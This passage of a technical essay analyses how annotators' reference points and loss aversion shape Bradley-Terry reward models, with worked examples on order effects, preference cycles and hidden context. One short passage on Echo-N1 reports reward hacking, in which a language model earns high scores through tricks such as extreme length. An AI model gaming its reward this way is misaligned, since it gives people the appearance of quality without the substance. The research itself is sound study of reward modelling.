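Shen and colleagues obtained similar results when an algorithm selected which pairs to label. With 500 prompts and ten answers to each, there are 22,500 possible same-prompt pairs and, by their count, about 25 million cross-prompt pairs. For all eight selection methods they tried, cross-prompt pairs made learning more efficient in most cases.

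This is good evidence that cross-prompt pairs can improve rankings, but almost no evidence about levels. Both teams measured how well a reward model orders or selects answers within a prompt, and shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount doesn't affect that. Cross-prompt comparisons were also easy to simulate, because a golden reward model can score any answer to any prompt. If its developers fitted it to same-prompt pairs, as is usual, its own levels were by-products of training.

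Human annotators comparing answers to different prompts could interpret the question in different ways. One might judge each answer by the standard of its own prompt, and rate five points for a user who wanted five the same as three points for a user who wanted three. Another might judge which answer is more useful, and prefer almost any medical advice to a good limerick. Levels based on usefulness would mostly reflect the importance of the topic, so developers who want to learn about reference points would need to tell annotators to judge each answer by its own prompt's standard.

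### Ratings and labels of acceptability

Absolute ratings constrain reward levels more directly than comparisons do. If a reward model has to predict that an answer received four out of five, adding a constant to its predictions makes them worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine the two kinds of data in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They fit one linear layer of their network to chosen and rejected answers and another to ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. Both layers use the same internal features.

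The ratings determine the level of the scores from the layer that predicts them. The Bradley-Terry layer is still trained only on differences between scores, so the ratings can affect its level only through the features the two layers share. Zhang and colleagues found that joint training made it harder for a language model to get high scores with poor answers to unfamiliar kinds of prompts. They did not test whether scores became comparable between prompts, and they normalized the reward curves to start from zero.

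Ratings also don't show what the rater counts as neutral. Three out of five may mean "about what I expected" to one rater and "mediocre" to another. Ratings are harder to collect too, and Zhang and colleagues name the shortage of good multi-attribute ratings as a main weakness of models trained on ratings alone.

Labels of acceptable or unacceptable give direct information about a threshold. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting annotators reject all the answers. They treat rejection as an extra option whose utility C(x) depends on the prompt, and define an answer's score as its utility minus C(x). This score equals the log-odds of choosing the answer over rejection, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt would now change the predicted choices. An answer that annotators accept half the time when it is the only one on offer scores zero.

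The test of this idea used a small language model trained to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the simulated annotator. When the system picked the best of 32 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts, it accepted 210 reviews that the classifier rated unacceptable. A version that generated two batches of 16, with a stricter cutoff for acceptance, reduced this to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The test shows that a score with a fixed zero can be useful. But the simulated annotator gave rejection a utility of zero for every prompt, so the experiment did not test whether a reward model can learn a threshold that varies between prompts.

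The threshold of acceptability may also differ from the reference point. A user who expects five correct points may be disappointed by four and still accept them. If annotators accept a four-point answer half the time, it scores 0, a five-point answer scores 2.25 and a six-point answer scores 3.25. The kink is at the reference point of five, one point above the zero. To place the zero at the reference point, developers would have to ask annotators whether an answer was better or worse than they expected.

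Some existing data could help. Rho and Lee point out that the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset has a label for pairs in which neither response is valid, but that its creators excluded those pairs when preparing the training data. Labels that researchers derive from ordinary comparisons can't replace this information, because they use only the original choice and so add nothing about the reference point. In most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled the chosen answer in each pair desirable and the rejected one undesirable. If a seven-point answer beats a six-point answer, this method labels the six-point answer undesirable even for a user who wanted five.

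They also list ways of turning ratings into such labels, and each implies a different reference point. If the cutoff is the same for all prompts, every answer to a difficult prompt may count as a loss. If the cutoff is instead the average rating of answers to the same prompt, some answers will count as gains even if all of them are poor.

### Comparing every answer with a baseline

A developer could also choose one baseline answer for each prompt, such as an older language model's output, and have annotators compare new answers with it. Setting the baseline's score to zero fixes h(x), by the same arithmetic as the option to reject. Evaluators already collect such comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues, for example, measured how often judges preferred a trained model's answer to a fixed target answer.

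These scores would be comparable between prompts only if the baselines were equally good relative to what people expected. Suppose the older model always gives four correct points. Its answer has value 1 for a user who expects three and −2.25 for a user who expects five. Setting both values to zero shifts the two prompts' scores relative to each other by 3.25, regardless of the new answers. A short refusal would be an even less stable baseline, since it may be right for a dangerous request and useless to someone buying a car.

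The baseline could also change the judgement it is meant to measure. An annotator who sees a four-point answer beside every new one may start treating four points as normal, even when the user asked for five.

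## When the other response is the reference point

An annotator comparing two answers can judge each against the other instead of against an outside standard. If one answer to the used-car question has six correct points and the other has five, the annotator sees the first as a gain of one point and the second as a loss of one. In the simplest case, the Bradley-Terry model fits every choice made this way, even though its score for an answer cannot depend on the competing answer. However, the fitted score has no kink and gives no estimate of λ.

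### How the kink cancels

Let d be the number of correct points in one answer minus the number in the other. The two answers then have values v(d) and v(−d). With logistic noise, the log-odds of choosing the answer with value v(d) are

g(d) = v(d) − v(−d).

In the running example, a positive d gives v(d) = d and v(−d) = −λd, so

g(d) = d + λd = (1 + λ)d.

A negative d gives the same formula. At λ = 2.25 the log-odds are 3.25d, so a score of 3.25 per correct point reproduces every choice probability, and loss aversion only changes the scale of the scores. For example, annotators prefer six points to five 96.3% of the time, and five to four equally often.

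Rewriting the value function shows where the kink went:

v(z) = ½(1 + λ)z − ½(λ − 1)|z|.

The first term is linear. The second is a penalty for differing from the reference point in either direction, and it is the only source of the kink. When each answer is the other's reference point, |z| is the same for both, so the penalties are equal and cancel.

The log-odds still contain the factor 1 + λ, but no number of comparisons can separate λ from the value of a correct point. An annotator without loss aversion who values each point at 1.625 would also have log-odds of 3.25d. So would an annotator with a smaller λ and correspondingly less noise.

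The same cancellation happens with several attributes. In the earlier pair, one answer has six correct points and clarity 2, and the other has four correct points and clarity 4. As before, an answer is worth −2.5 when judged against the other, but now both answers are judged this way, so the log-odds are zero and the annotator has no preference. Loss aversion favours whichever answer is the reference point, so it favours neither when each is the reference point for the other.

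If λ differs between attributes, loss aversion does change the choices. Suppose λ is 2.25 for correct points and 1 for clarity. A correct point then adds 3.25 to the score and a unit of clarity adds 2, even though the annotator values gains in the two equally. Bradley-Terry still fits, and someone reading the score would conclude that the annotator cares more about correctness.

### Regret, and what a third option reveals

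A similar result comes from transport research. Chorus (2010), in *A New Model of Random Regret Minimization*, assumes that travellers choose the option they expect to regret least. If a rejected option is better on some attribute by an amount A, after weighting for importance, the regret on that attribute is ln(1 + e^A). This is close to A when the rejected option is much better and close to zero when it is much worse, so a large shortfall in the chosen option adds far more regret than an equally large advantage removes.

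With a weight of 1 per correct point, choosing five points over six brings a regret of 1.31, and choosing six over five brings 0.31. The difference is exactly 1. For a gap of two points the regrets are 2.13 and 0.13, and the difference is exactly 2. This happens because 1 + e^A equals e^A(1 + e^(−A)), so that

ln(1 + e^A) − ln(1 + e^(−A)) = A.

Adding up the attributes gives an ordinary weighted sum, so with two options the regret model is the standard logit model. The regret curve bends gradually, so the cancellation doesn't depend on two straight segments. It happens with any value function that is a straight line plus a part that is the same for a gain and a loss of equal size.

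The asymmetry returns when there is a third option. In an example from Chorus, one option scores 1 and 2 on two equally important attributes, another scores 2 and 1, and a compromise scores 1.5 on both. A standard logit model gives each a one-third chance. The regret model gives the compromise 37%, because it doesn't fall far short of either rival. The loss-averse annotator of the running example, adding up gains and losses against both rivals, would choose the compromise 48% of the time. Annotators who pick the best of three answers could therefore reveal an asymmetry that doesn't show up in pairwise comparisons. Detecting it may take a lot of data, though, because on four sets of travel choices, the regret model did only slightly better than standard logit on six of eight measures of fit and prediction, and slightly worse on one.

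Chorus also warns against using the model when people can decline every option, because a set of excellent options can cause as much regret as a set of poor ones.

### When people expect what they will choose

Under some conditions λ disappears from riskless choice altogether. This can happen in the model mentioned earlier that adds ordinary value to gain-loss value, which comes from Kőszegi and Rabin's *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006). Its two parts are called consumption utility and gain-loss utility, and the reference point is what the person recently expected. Those expectations have to be realistic, so a plan is a personal equilibrium only if the person would carry it out after expecting to. A preferred personal equilibrium is the personal equilibrium with the highest expected utility in advance.

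By their Proposition 3, when nothing is uncertain, the preferred personal equilibria are exactly the options with the highest consumption utility. People who get what they expected experience neither gain nor loss, so a sure plan is worth only its consumption utility, and the best plan has the most. They will also stick to that plan, because any alternative has at most the same consumption utility. Its losses across attributes are therefore at least as large as its gains, and loss aversion gives the losses extra weight.

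The proposition assumes that the person knows the available options, that each has a certain outcome, and that the choice may include lotteries over them. It also relies on assumption A3′, that gain-loss utility is linear on each side of zero. The alternative, A3 (diminishing sensitivity), would not be enough, because many small gains could then outweigh one large loss and tempt the person away from the best plan. The proposition describes a person who chooses without noise, so it does not predict how often annotators would go against the ranking.

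Plain personal equilibrium can allow more than one choice at the same price. Kőszegi and Rabin use the example of a shopper who values a pair of shoes at $1. A shopper who expects to buy the shoes will feel going without them as a loss, while one who expects to keep the money will feel paying as a loss. If gain-loss utility has the same weight as consumption utility and λ is 2.25, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria at any price between about $0.62 and $1.63. The preferred equilibrium is to buy only if the price is below $1, but a shopper who already expects to buy the shoes may pay $1.50.

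An annotator who has read one answer and got used to it is in a similar position when the second answer appears.

### The response that appears first

Suppose the annotator uses the first answer as the reference point. The first answer then has a value of zero, and the second has a value of v(d), where d is now its number of correct points minus the number in the first. If the second answer has one more correct point, it wins with log-odds of 1. If it has one fewer, the first answer wins with log-odds of 2.25. The better answer is therefore more likely to win when it comes first.

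| Gap between the answers | Better answer wins if the worse comes first | Better answer wins if it comes first | Average over random order | Log-odds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | 0.731 | 0.905 | 0.818 | 1.50 |
| Two points | 0.881 | 0.989 | 0.935 | 2.66 |

A developer who shows the answers in random order and records only which one won sees the averages across both orders. These averages contain no kink, since the step from four points to five is the same size as the step from five to six. They also deviate slightly from Bradley-Terry. Two one-point steps add up to log-odds of 3.00, so under Bradley-Terry annotators would prefer the better answer 95.3% of the time when the gap is two points, but they prefer it only 93.5% of the time.

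A developer who records which answer came first can recover λ by adding an order term c to the model. The log-odds of choosing the second answer are then its score minus the first answer's score, plus c. For pairs one point apart, the scores differ by 1.625 and c is −0.625. A one-point gain is therefore worth 1.625 − 0.625 = 1 and a one-point loss 1.625 + 0.625 = 2.25, so their ratio gives the correct λ of 2.25. Randomizing the order without recording it removes this evidence, as does reducing the data to "chosen" and "rejected".

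But the order term can't be a constant. For pairs two points apart it has to be −1.25, because the penalty for differing from the first answer grows with the difference. This helps distinguish loss aversion from a simple habit of picking the first answer, because the habit would also show up between two equally good five-point answers, where loss aversion predicts an even split. Answers with different strengths provide an even clearer test. Between the answer with six correct points and clarity 2 and the one with four correct points and clarity 4, loss aversion predicts that whichever comes first wins 92% of the time.

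Interpreting the ratio as λ still requires the usual assumptions, including that noise is equal in both orders and that correct points have no ordinary value. The developer also needs to know which answer the annotator read first, which may not be the one on the left. An annotator who goes back and forth between the answers may treat each as the reference point for the other, which would remove the order effect and the evidence for λ.

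### Diminishing sensitivity does break Bradley-Terry

The cancellation for mutual comparison relied on straight lines. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, the log-odds for a positive gap become

g(d) = (1 + λ)d^0.88.

A gap of one point still gives log-odds of 3.25. Under Bradley-Terry, log-odds must add, so a gap of two points should give 6.50. It gives only 5.98, so no set of scores can fit all three comparisons exactly. The mismatch is small and would be hard to notice at these values. The better answer loses about 25 times in 10,000, rather than the 15 that adding the log-odds predicts. If the annotators were so noisy that all the log-odds shrank to a fifth, the better answer would win 76.8% of the time rather than the predicted 78.6%.

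The consequences can be more serious with three attributes. For example, an annotator might compare three responses on correct points, clarity and friendliness, each measured in units above some minimum.

| Response | Correct points | Clarity | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

B is one unit better than A on two attributes and two units worse on the third. Its log-odds against A are g(1) + g(1) − g(2) = 6.50 − 5.98 = 0.52, so B wins with probability 0.63. C beats B and A beats C with the same probability. Each response therefore wins 63% of its comparisons with one rival and 37% with the other. If annotators judge all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equal, and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair.

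This cycle comes from the curve, which makes two small advantages worth more than one advantage twice the size. Loss aversion only multiplies the log-odds, and without it (λ = 1) the same three responses still form a cycle, with probabilities of 0.58.

### Do people's preferences really cycle?

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) studied preferences formed by adding up a function of the difference on each attribute. He called this the additive difference model and proved when it allows cycles. With one attribute, cycles never occur. With two, preferences are always transitive only if both attributes have the same function, apart from a change of units. With three or more, every function must be linear. So if an annotator compares answers this way on three or more attributes and even one function is curved, some of the possible answers must form a cycle.

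To look for cycles, Tversky asked Harvard students to choose between pairs of gambles. The five gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, with the prize falling as the chance of winning rose. He showed the chances only as black sectors on a disc, which made small differences hard to see. From 18 students in a preliminary session, he selected the eight who seemed likely to have intransitive preferences, and they judged every pair 20 times over five weeks.

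One of the eight students chose the gamble with the bigger prize in each of the four neighbouring pairs, 75%, 85%, 80% and 85% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the student should then choose the gamble with the biggest prize over the one with the smallest 99.7% of the time, but did so only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students had a cycle like this in their majority choices, and Tversky judged the result statistically significant for five.

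A second experiment is closer to annotation, because it involved no gambles. Students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Among the 15 students Tversky selected, 31% of triples were intransitive, while the best-fitting transitive model predicted 20%. None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive. Tversky thought that people are more likely to compare options attribute by attribute when the display presents one attribute at a time, and more likely to judge each option as a whole when the options appear one after another. If that is right, a rubric that asks annotators to compare correctness, then clarity, then tone makes cycles more likely.

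Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that most such data don't show intransitive preferences. In their example, a dissertation adviser always picks the meeting place nearest to that day's classroom. Each day's ranking of the three places is transitive, but over the week A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If someone switches between transitive rankings, their choice probabilities must satisfy P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1 for any three options. Six of Tversky's eight students violated some of these inequalities, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. In a new experiment with 18 people and three sets of gambles, they found significant violations for one person. They couldn't test Tversky's applicant experiment this way, because the students in it judged each pair only three times.

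*Risky decision making* reports that later attempts to replicate Tversky's gambling study did not find the same pattern. But Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, count several successful replications and cite Bayesian analyses of four of them, which found strong evidence against a mixture of transitive rankings for about a quarter of participants. Their own reanalysis found that models with intransitive preferences fitted best for two thirds of the participants for whom they could make a prediction. A reasonable reading is that some people have cyclic preferences when the options tend to produce them, and that cycles are probably rare elsewhere.

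The dispute matters less for reward models than it might seem, because a score fitted to all annotators can misrepresent their preferences even if each annotator is rational. The probabilities of 0.63 in the example satisfy the inequalities of Regenwetter and colleagues, since 0.63 + 0.63 − 0.37 is 0.89. Annotators with transitive rankings could produce them if 88% were split equally between the rankings B-A-C, A-C-B and C-B-A, and the other 12% equally between the three opposite rankings. Bradley-Terry scores would still predict 0.5 for every pair. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that a single reward cannot represent a cycle and that it may summarize varied annotators badly.

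### Models that score the pair

A model that takes both responses as input can give each pair its own log-odds, so it can represent the cycle. In the simplest design, developers put the prompt and both responses into one text and train a language model to predict the winner. The model could also represent the effect of reading order if developers recorded the order in which annotators saw the responses.

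In practice, the order of the two responses is mostly a nuisance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that models that take both responses as input give different predictions when the responses swap places, and that their output remains highly asymmetric even after the training data is shuffled. This asymmetry comes from how the network processes text and is not evidence of loss aversion in annotators. Average accuracy can conceal it. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on evaluating generated images, notes that when a model picks a different winner in each order, the pair contributes exactly 50% to an average over both orders.

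The joint design also takes more computation, since comparing every pair among 32 responses requires 496 evaluations, against 32 for a scalar score. Sorting requires far fewer comparisons, and *PaTaRM* (2025) lists the computation for pairwise models as proportional to N log N for N responses. But sorting is only reliable when preferences are transitive. When A, B and C form a cycle, the winner depends on which pair is compared first. C wins if the algorithm starts with A and B, and A wins if it starts with B and C.

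Zhang and colleagues' general preference model avoids most of this extra computation by processing each response separately, but it gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the smallest version, each response is an arrow of fixed length in a plane, and the log-odds between two responses are proportional to the sine of the angle between their arrows. Placing B, A and C at 120-degree intervals, with a multiplier of 0.6, gives log-odds of 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.52 at each step of the cycle. If the arrows can vary in length, Bradley-Terry is the special case in which one coordinate is the score and the other is a constant. With enough coordinates, the model can represent any set of log-odds that change sign when the responses are swapped. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this type of formula to a generalization of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory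 that permits cycles.

This flexibility lets the model represent diminishing sensitivity but not recover λ. When each response is the reference point for the other, λ affects annotators' choices only through the overall scale, so fitting a more flexible model to the same choices can't isolate it. A general preference model also can't represent loss aversion relative to the first response, because swapping the responses must flip the sign of its log-odds without changing their size.

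Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four artificial sets of cyclic preferences, built from ratings of honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. The model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50% and 63% right. This shows that the model can learn a cycle, but not that annotators' preferences contain many. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Cycles probably don't explain these gains, because a benchmark made of separate pairs, each with a known winner, can't contain a cycle, and a suitable scalar score could get every pair right. The extra coordinates may make the network easier to train.

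The benefits for the finished language model are less clear. In 12 comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, training with the general preference model always produced a higher raw win rate than training with Bradley-Terry. After a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, the win rate was lower in 10 of the 12. In one case the average answer grew from 1,969 tokens to 3,249.

Without a single score, there is also no "best response" until the developer chooses an opponent. Zhang and colleagues train a language model to do well against another model, usually its own earlier version. The best reply would be B if that opponent always gave answer A, and C if it always gave B. If the opponent gave all three answers equally often, they would all do equally well against it. The opponent therefore partly serves as a reference point, but the developer chooses it, not the annotators.

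Pair-dependent models may also need more data. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, compare two estimators in a simple case where a scalar score is correct. One estimates each pair's probability only from judgements of that pair. The other estimates a score for each response, pooling all the comparisons that include it. The guaranteed limit on the largest error is higher for the separate estimates by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of responses. By their formulas, at 95% confidence, it is about 1.9 times as high for ten responses and six times for a hundred. These are upper limits, not measured errors, and a general preference model shares information between pairs, so its disadvantage should be smaller. The effect still matters because most preference datasets have very few judgements per response.

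A scalar score therefore seems a sensible default for curves as gentle as the one Tversky and Kahneman estimated. Doubling a gap multiplies the log-odds by 1.84 instead of 2, and cycles appear only when the advantages of two answers nearly balance. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes a middle course that separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. A developer who finds a large cyclic part has reason to doubt the scalar score. A small cyclic part, however, is not evidence that annotators lack loss aversion, because straight-line loss aversion produces no cycles when each answer is the reference point for the other.

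## When the reference point is hidden and varies

Annotators may judge two answers against a standard that appears in neither the answers nor the prompt, such as an earlier draft or what they have come to expect from the task. Each annotator's choices can still fit a Bradley-Terry model. But if the standard differs between annotators and the dataset doesn't record it, the reward model has to fit a mixture of their choices, which can be very different from the choices of any one annotator.

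### Opposite preferences that average to nothing

In the earlier pair, answer A, written (2, 0), has two more correct points, and answer B, written (0, 2), has two more units of clarity. Suppose half the annotators have just read a draft like A, the other half have just read a draft like B, and each annotator treats that draft as the reference point. As before, the answer that matches the reference point is worth 0 and the other is worth −2.5, so the first group chooses A with probability σ(2.5) = 0.924 and the second group chooses A with probability 0.076.

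Together, the annotators choose A exactly half the time. A scalar reward model therefore gives A and B the same score, as if the annotators were indifferent, although each of them strongly prefers one. If 70% of them had read the draft like A, A would win 67% of the time and score 0.71 higher than B. That gap would change if the developer handed out the drafts differently.

Annotators who really were indifferent would produce the same totals, but repeated judgements could be used to distinguish the two cases. If each annotator judged the pair twice with the same draft in mind, their two choices would agree 86% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent annotators.

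Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior*, describe a person like this with a "book" of preferences, with one ranking for each reference point and one for choices without a reference point. In one of their examples, the person keeps whichever of two options is the reference point and is indifferent when there is none. The scalar model's equal scores match the ranking without a reference point, which none of the annotators used. In another example, the person always prefers the option that is not the reference point. Loss aversion can't produce this if value is linear in gains and in losses, because when the gains from switching outweigh the losses, switching back turns those gains into losses, which count for more.

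Their main condition for such a book to exist is that choices made from the same reference point are consistent with each other, though choices made from different reference points may conflict. Bradley-Terry has a similar requirement: log-odds only have to add among choices that share a reference point, provided the model's input identifies which choices those are.

### Adding the reference point to the input

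If the model also receives the reference point s, its score becomes r(x, s, y). The two answers can then score 0 and −2.5 when s is the draft like A, and −2.5 and 0 when s is the draft like B. With these scores, the model reproduces both probabilities exactly, for the same reason as when the prompt stated the number five. But the effect of s has to depend on the answer. A network that only learned to add some number h(s) to every score would predict 50% for both groups, because h(s) cancels like any prompt-level shift.

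In revision tasks, it is easy to give the model the reference point, because the draft is usually part of the conversation and only has to stay in the input. For other tasks, developers could ask annotators what they expect before showing them the answers, and store the reply with the choice. Asking might lead annotators to form an expectation they would not otherwise have had, but the model would at least have access to it.

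Some reward models already take a second text as input. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) presents PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model that reads a reference answer and a generated answer and predicts a rating from 1 to 5. This design could represent a reference point, but PrefBERT's reference answer is an example answer that the developers supply. An annotator who expected three correct points doesn't start to expect eight just because the developers have an answer with eight.

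Comparing with a fixed answer can also help for reasons unrelated to anyone's reference point. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a language model for empathetic conversation, using as the reward either the raw score from WorldPM, an existing scalar reward model, or WorldPM's predicted probability that a response beats a fixed high-quality answer. Using the probability delayed reward hacking, in which the language model earns high scores through tricks such as extreme length, until about 4,000 samples. If WorldPM computes that probability from the difference between two scores, as scalar models normally do, the fixed answer cannot change how it ranks responses to a prompt. The benefit probably comes from the probability levelling off near 1, which leaves little to gain from an extreme score.

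### How averaging smooths the kink

When the developer leaves s out, the natural hope is that the fitted score will at least be an average of the annotators' values. Even a perfect average would have lost the kink. In the running example, let t be the number of correct points an annotator expects, minus five. The annotator's value for an answer is v(q − t), which rises by λ per point while q is below t and by 1 per point afterwards. If p(q) is the share of annotators whose reference point lies above q, the slope of the mean value is

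λ · p(q) + 1 · (1 − p(q)) = 1 + (λ − 1) · p(q).

The slope can only jump where many annotators share a reference point. If expectations are spread evenly from four to six correct points, t is uniform between −1 and 1, and p(q) = (1 − q)/2 in that range. At λ = 2.25, the slope falls steadily from 2.25 at q = −1 to 1.625 at q = 0 and 1 at q = 1, so the curve bends gradually instead of having a kink. The fourth correct point adds 2.25, the fifth 1.94, the sixth 1.31 and the seventh 1.

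Loss aversion is harder to see when expectations vary more widely. With expectations between two and eight points, the fifth point adds 1.73 to the mean value and the sixth adds 1.52, a ratio of only 1.14. Comparing the slope below two points with the slope above eight still gives the full ratio of 2.25, but few datasets will have many answers that bad and that good to the same question. If half the annotators were first-time buyers who expected three points and half were mechanics who expected eight, the mean value would instead have two weaker kinks, with a slope of 2.25 below three points, 1.625 between three and eight, and 1 above eight.

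A bend is much harder to interpret than a kink. Annotators with no reference point, who care a little less about each additional correct point, could produce the same curve. A researcher who assumes loss aversion can infer that reference points are most common where the slope falls fastest, but can't justify that assumption from the curve alone.

### Choices and values average differently

A reward model learns from choices, and the choice rates in its data are the average of σ(difference) over reference points. Scores equal to the mean values would instead predict σ(average difference), so the fitted score is not an average of values. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, which limits how much a strong preference can move the average choice rate. The results below assume expectations spread evenly from four to six points.

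| Correct points in the two answers | Average difference in value | Probability from the average difference | Average of the annotators' probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five and four | 1.94 | 0.874 | 0.867 |
| Six and five | 1.31 | 0.788 | 0.780 |
| Six and four | 3.25 | 0.963 | 0.954 |

The log-odds of the last column are 1.88, 1.27 and 3.02. The first two add up to 3.14, not 3.02, so no Bradley-Terry score fits all three exactly, but the error is under one percentage point. Everyone here agrees that more correct points are better, and they disagree only about how much better. The gap between the two averages becomes important when reference points make people disagree about which answer is better.

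### Bradley-Terry as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this problem as one of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such choices ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others in the pool.

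Fitting raises or lowers each response's score until its average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average chance. The predicted chance against a given pool rises with the response's own score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

The result assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random from a fixed pool, and a model that can give each response any score, independently of the others. The fit must also have a finite solution, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees. A real reward model is trained on few comparisons per response and uses one network for all prompts, so at most we can say that it ranks responses by something like a Borda count. The result is harmless when log-odds add, because the Borda ranking then agrees with the true scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the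 underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who all assumed that the model was correct.

Hidden reference points can break that assumption. Suppose three quarters of the annotators are first-time buyers, who expect three correct points, and one quarter are mechanics, who expect eight. Both groups expect clarity 2, have λ = 2.25, and value a unit of clarity as much as a correct point, so they differ only in how many correct points they expect.

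| Answer | Correct points | Clarity | Value to a buyer | Value to a mechanic | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4 | 7 | 6 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Thorough | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Muddled | 8 | 1 | 2.75 | −2.25 | 1.5 |

If the pool contains only the clear and the thorough answer, annotators choose the clear one 55.3% of the time, so it gets the higher score even though its mean value is lower. The buyers prefer the clear answer by 1 and the mechanics prefer the thorough one by 4, but each choice counts as one vote, however strong the preference.

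When the developer adds the muddled answer, a worse version of one of the two good answers, the ranking reverses even though no annotator has changed their mind about those two. The clear answer beats the muddled one 75.9% of the time and the thorough answer beats it 90.5% of the time, so the average win rates are now 65.6% for clear, 67.6% for thorough and 16.8% for muddled. The best-fitting scores put thorough 0.06 above clear and predict that it wins 51.6% of their direct comparisons, but it still loses 55.3% of them.

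This sensitivity to the pool is a known weakness of the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues think it is especially relevant to language models, which tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer. Training can also magnify small gaps in reward. With β = 0.1 in the RLHF objective given earlier, a lead of 0.06 raises the ratio of the thorough answer's probability to the clear answer's to about 1.9 times its value in the starting model.

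A common way of cleaning the data changes the rule again. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. The clear answer wins both of its contests and returns to first place.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, except in some unusual cases, the fitted scores still rank responses by their mean value if the hidden context adds noise that is independent between responses and has the same distribution for each. A hidden reference point generally doesn't meet this condition because the same expectation affects every answer the annotator reads, so the deviations from the mean are not independent. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean value from comparisons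 alone, however many there are.

Their formula for the Borda count takes, for each person, the share of answers in the pool that the person values less than the one in question, and then averages these shares over people. An answer at the bottom of a mechanic's ranking therefore gets the same low share whether it falls slightly or disastrously short. The paper's example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of them are from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Mentioning the grant is a small nuisance to them and very valuable to the rest, but preference learning leads the chatbot to leave it out. The paper doesn't treat this as always a mistake, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences also has dangers.

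### Differences in taste that look like loss aversion

In the cases so far, variation between people has hidden loss aversion, but it can also make loss aversion appear when there is none. Bell and Lattin's *Looking for Loss Aversion in Scanner Panel Data* reanalyzed the orange-juice purchases in which Hardie, Johnson and Fader had found loss aversion, this time letting shoppers differ in how strongly they respond to price. The estimate of loss aversion then shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

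A developer who has recorded each annotator's expectations can still make the same mistake. Suppose nobody is loss-averse. Half the annotators are strict, value each correct point at 2.25 and expect 6 correct points. The other half are lenient, value each point at 1 and expect 4. Everyone judges the same four pairs, which have 3 and 4, 4 and 5, 5 and 6, and 6 and 7 correct points. Three of these pairs fall below the strict annotators' expectations, but only one falls below the lenient annotators'.

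The developer now fits one slope for losses and one for gains. Three quarters of the judgements coded as losses come from strict annotators, and the better answer wins 86.1% of the time, a log-odds of 1.83. Three quarters of those coded as gains come from lenient annotators, and the better answer wins 77.4% of the time, a log-odds of 1.23. The estimated λ is 1.48, which would seem believable because it is close to the published figures for brand choice.

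Randomly assigning annotators to prompts solves the problem when strict annotators happen to get the harder prompts, but it does nothing here because everyone already judges the same pairs. The bias arises because how much annotators care about each point is correlated with their expectations. The developer therefore has to fit a separate slope for each annotator and compare that annotator's choices above and below their own reference point. If annotators with high expectations cared less about each point, pooling would instead hide real loss aversion.

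### Annotators who disagree with themselves

These examples assume that each annotator has a stable reference point. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether annotators have stable preferences at all. They studied PRISM, in which people rated chatbot responses, and a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a person as inconsistent if that person scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart.

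By that measure, 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Even 20% is too high to ignore, but the exact rates are uncertain. A robustness check on PRISM with the same similarity threshold but far more pairs gives 55%, and the PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts.

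In the best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's classification of a prompt as harmful or harmless for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix describes simulations with five annotators at a time, in which 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half took part and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3%, and the two counts together are 18.7%. The 18.6% figure therefore seems to combine both simulations, and removing the inconsistent annotators probably flips closer to 11% of prompts.

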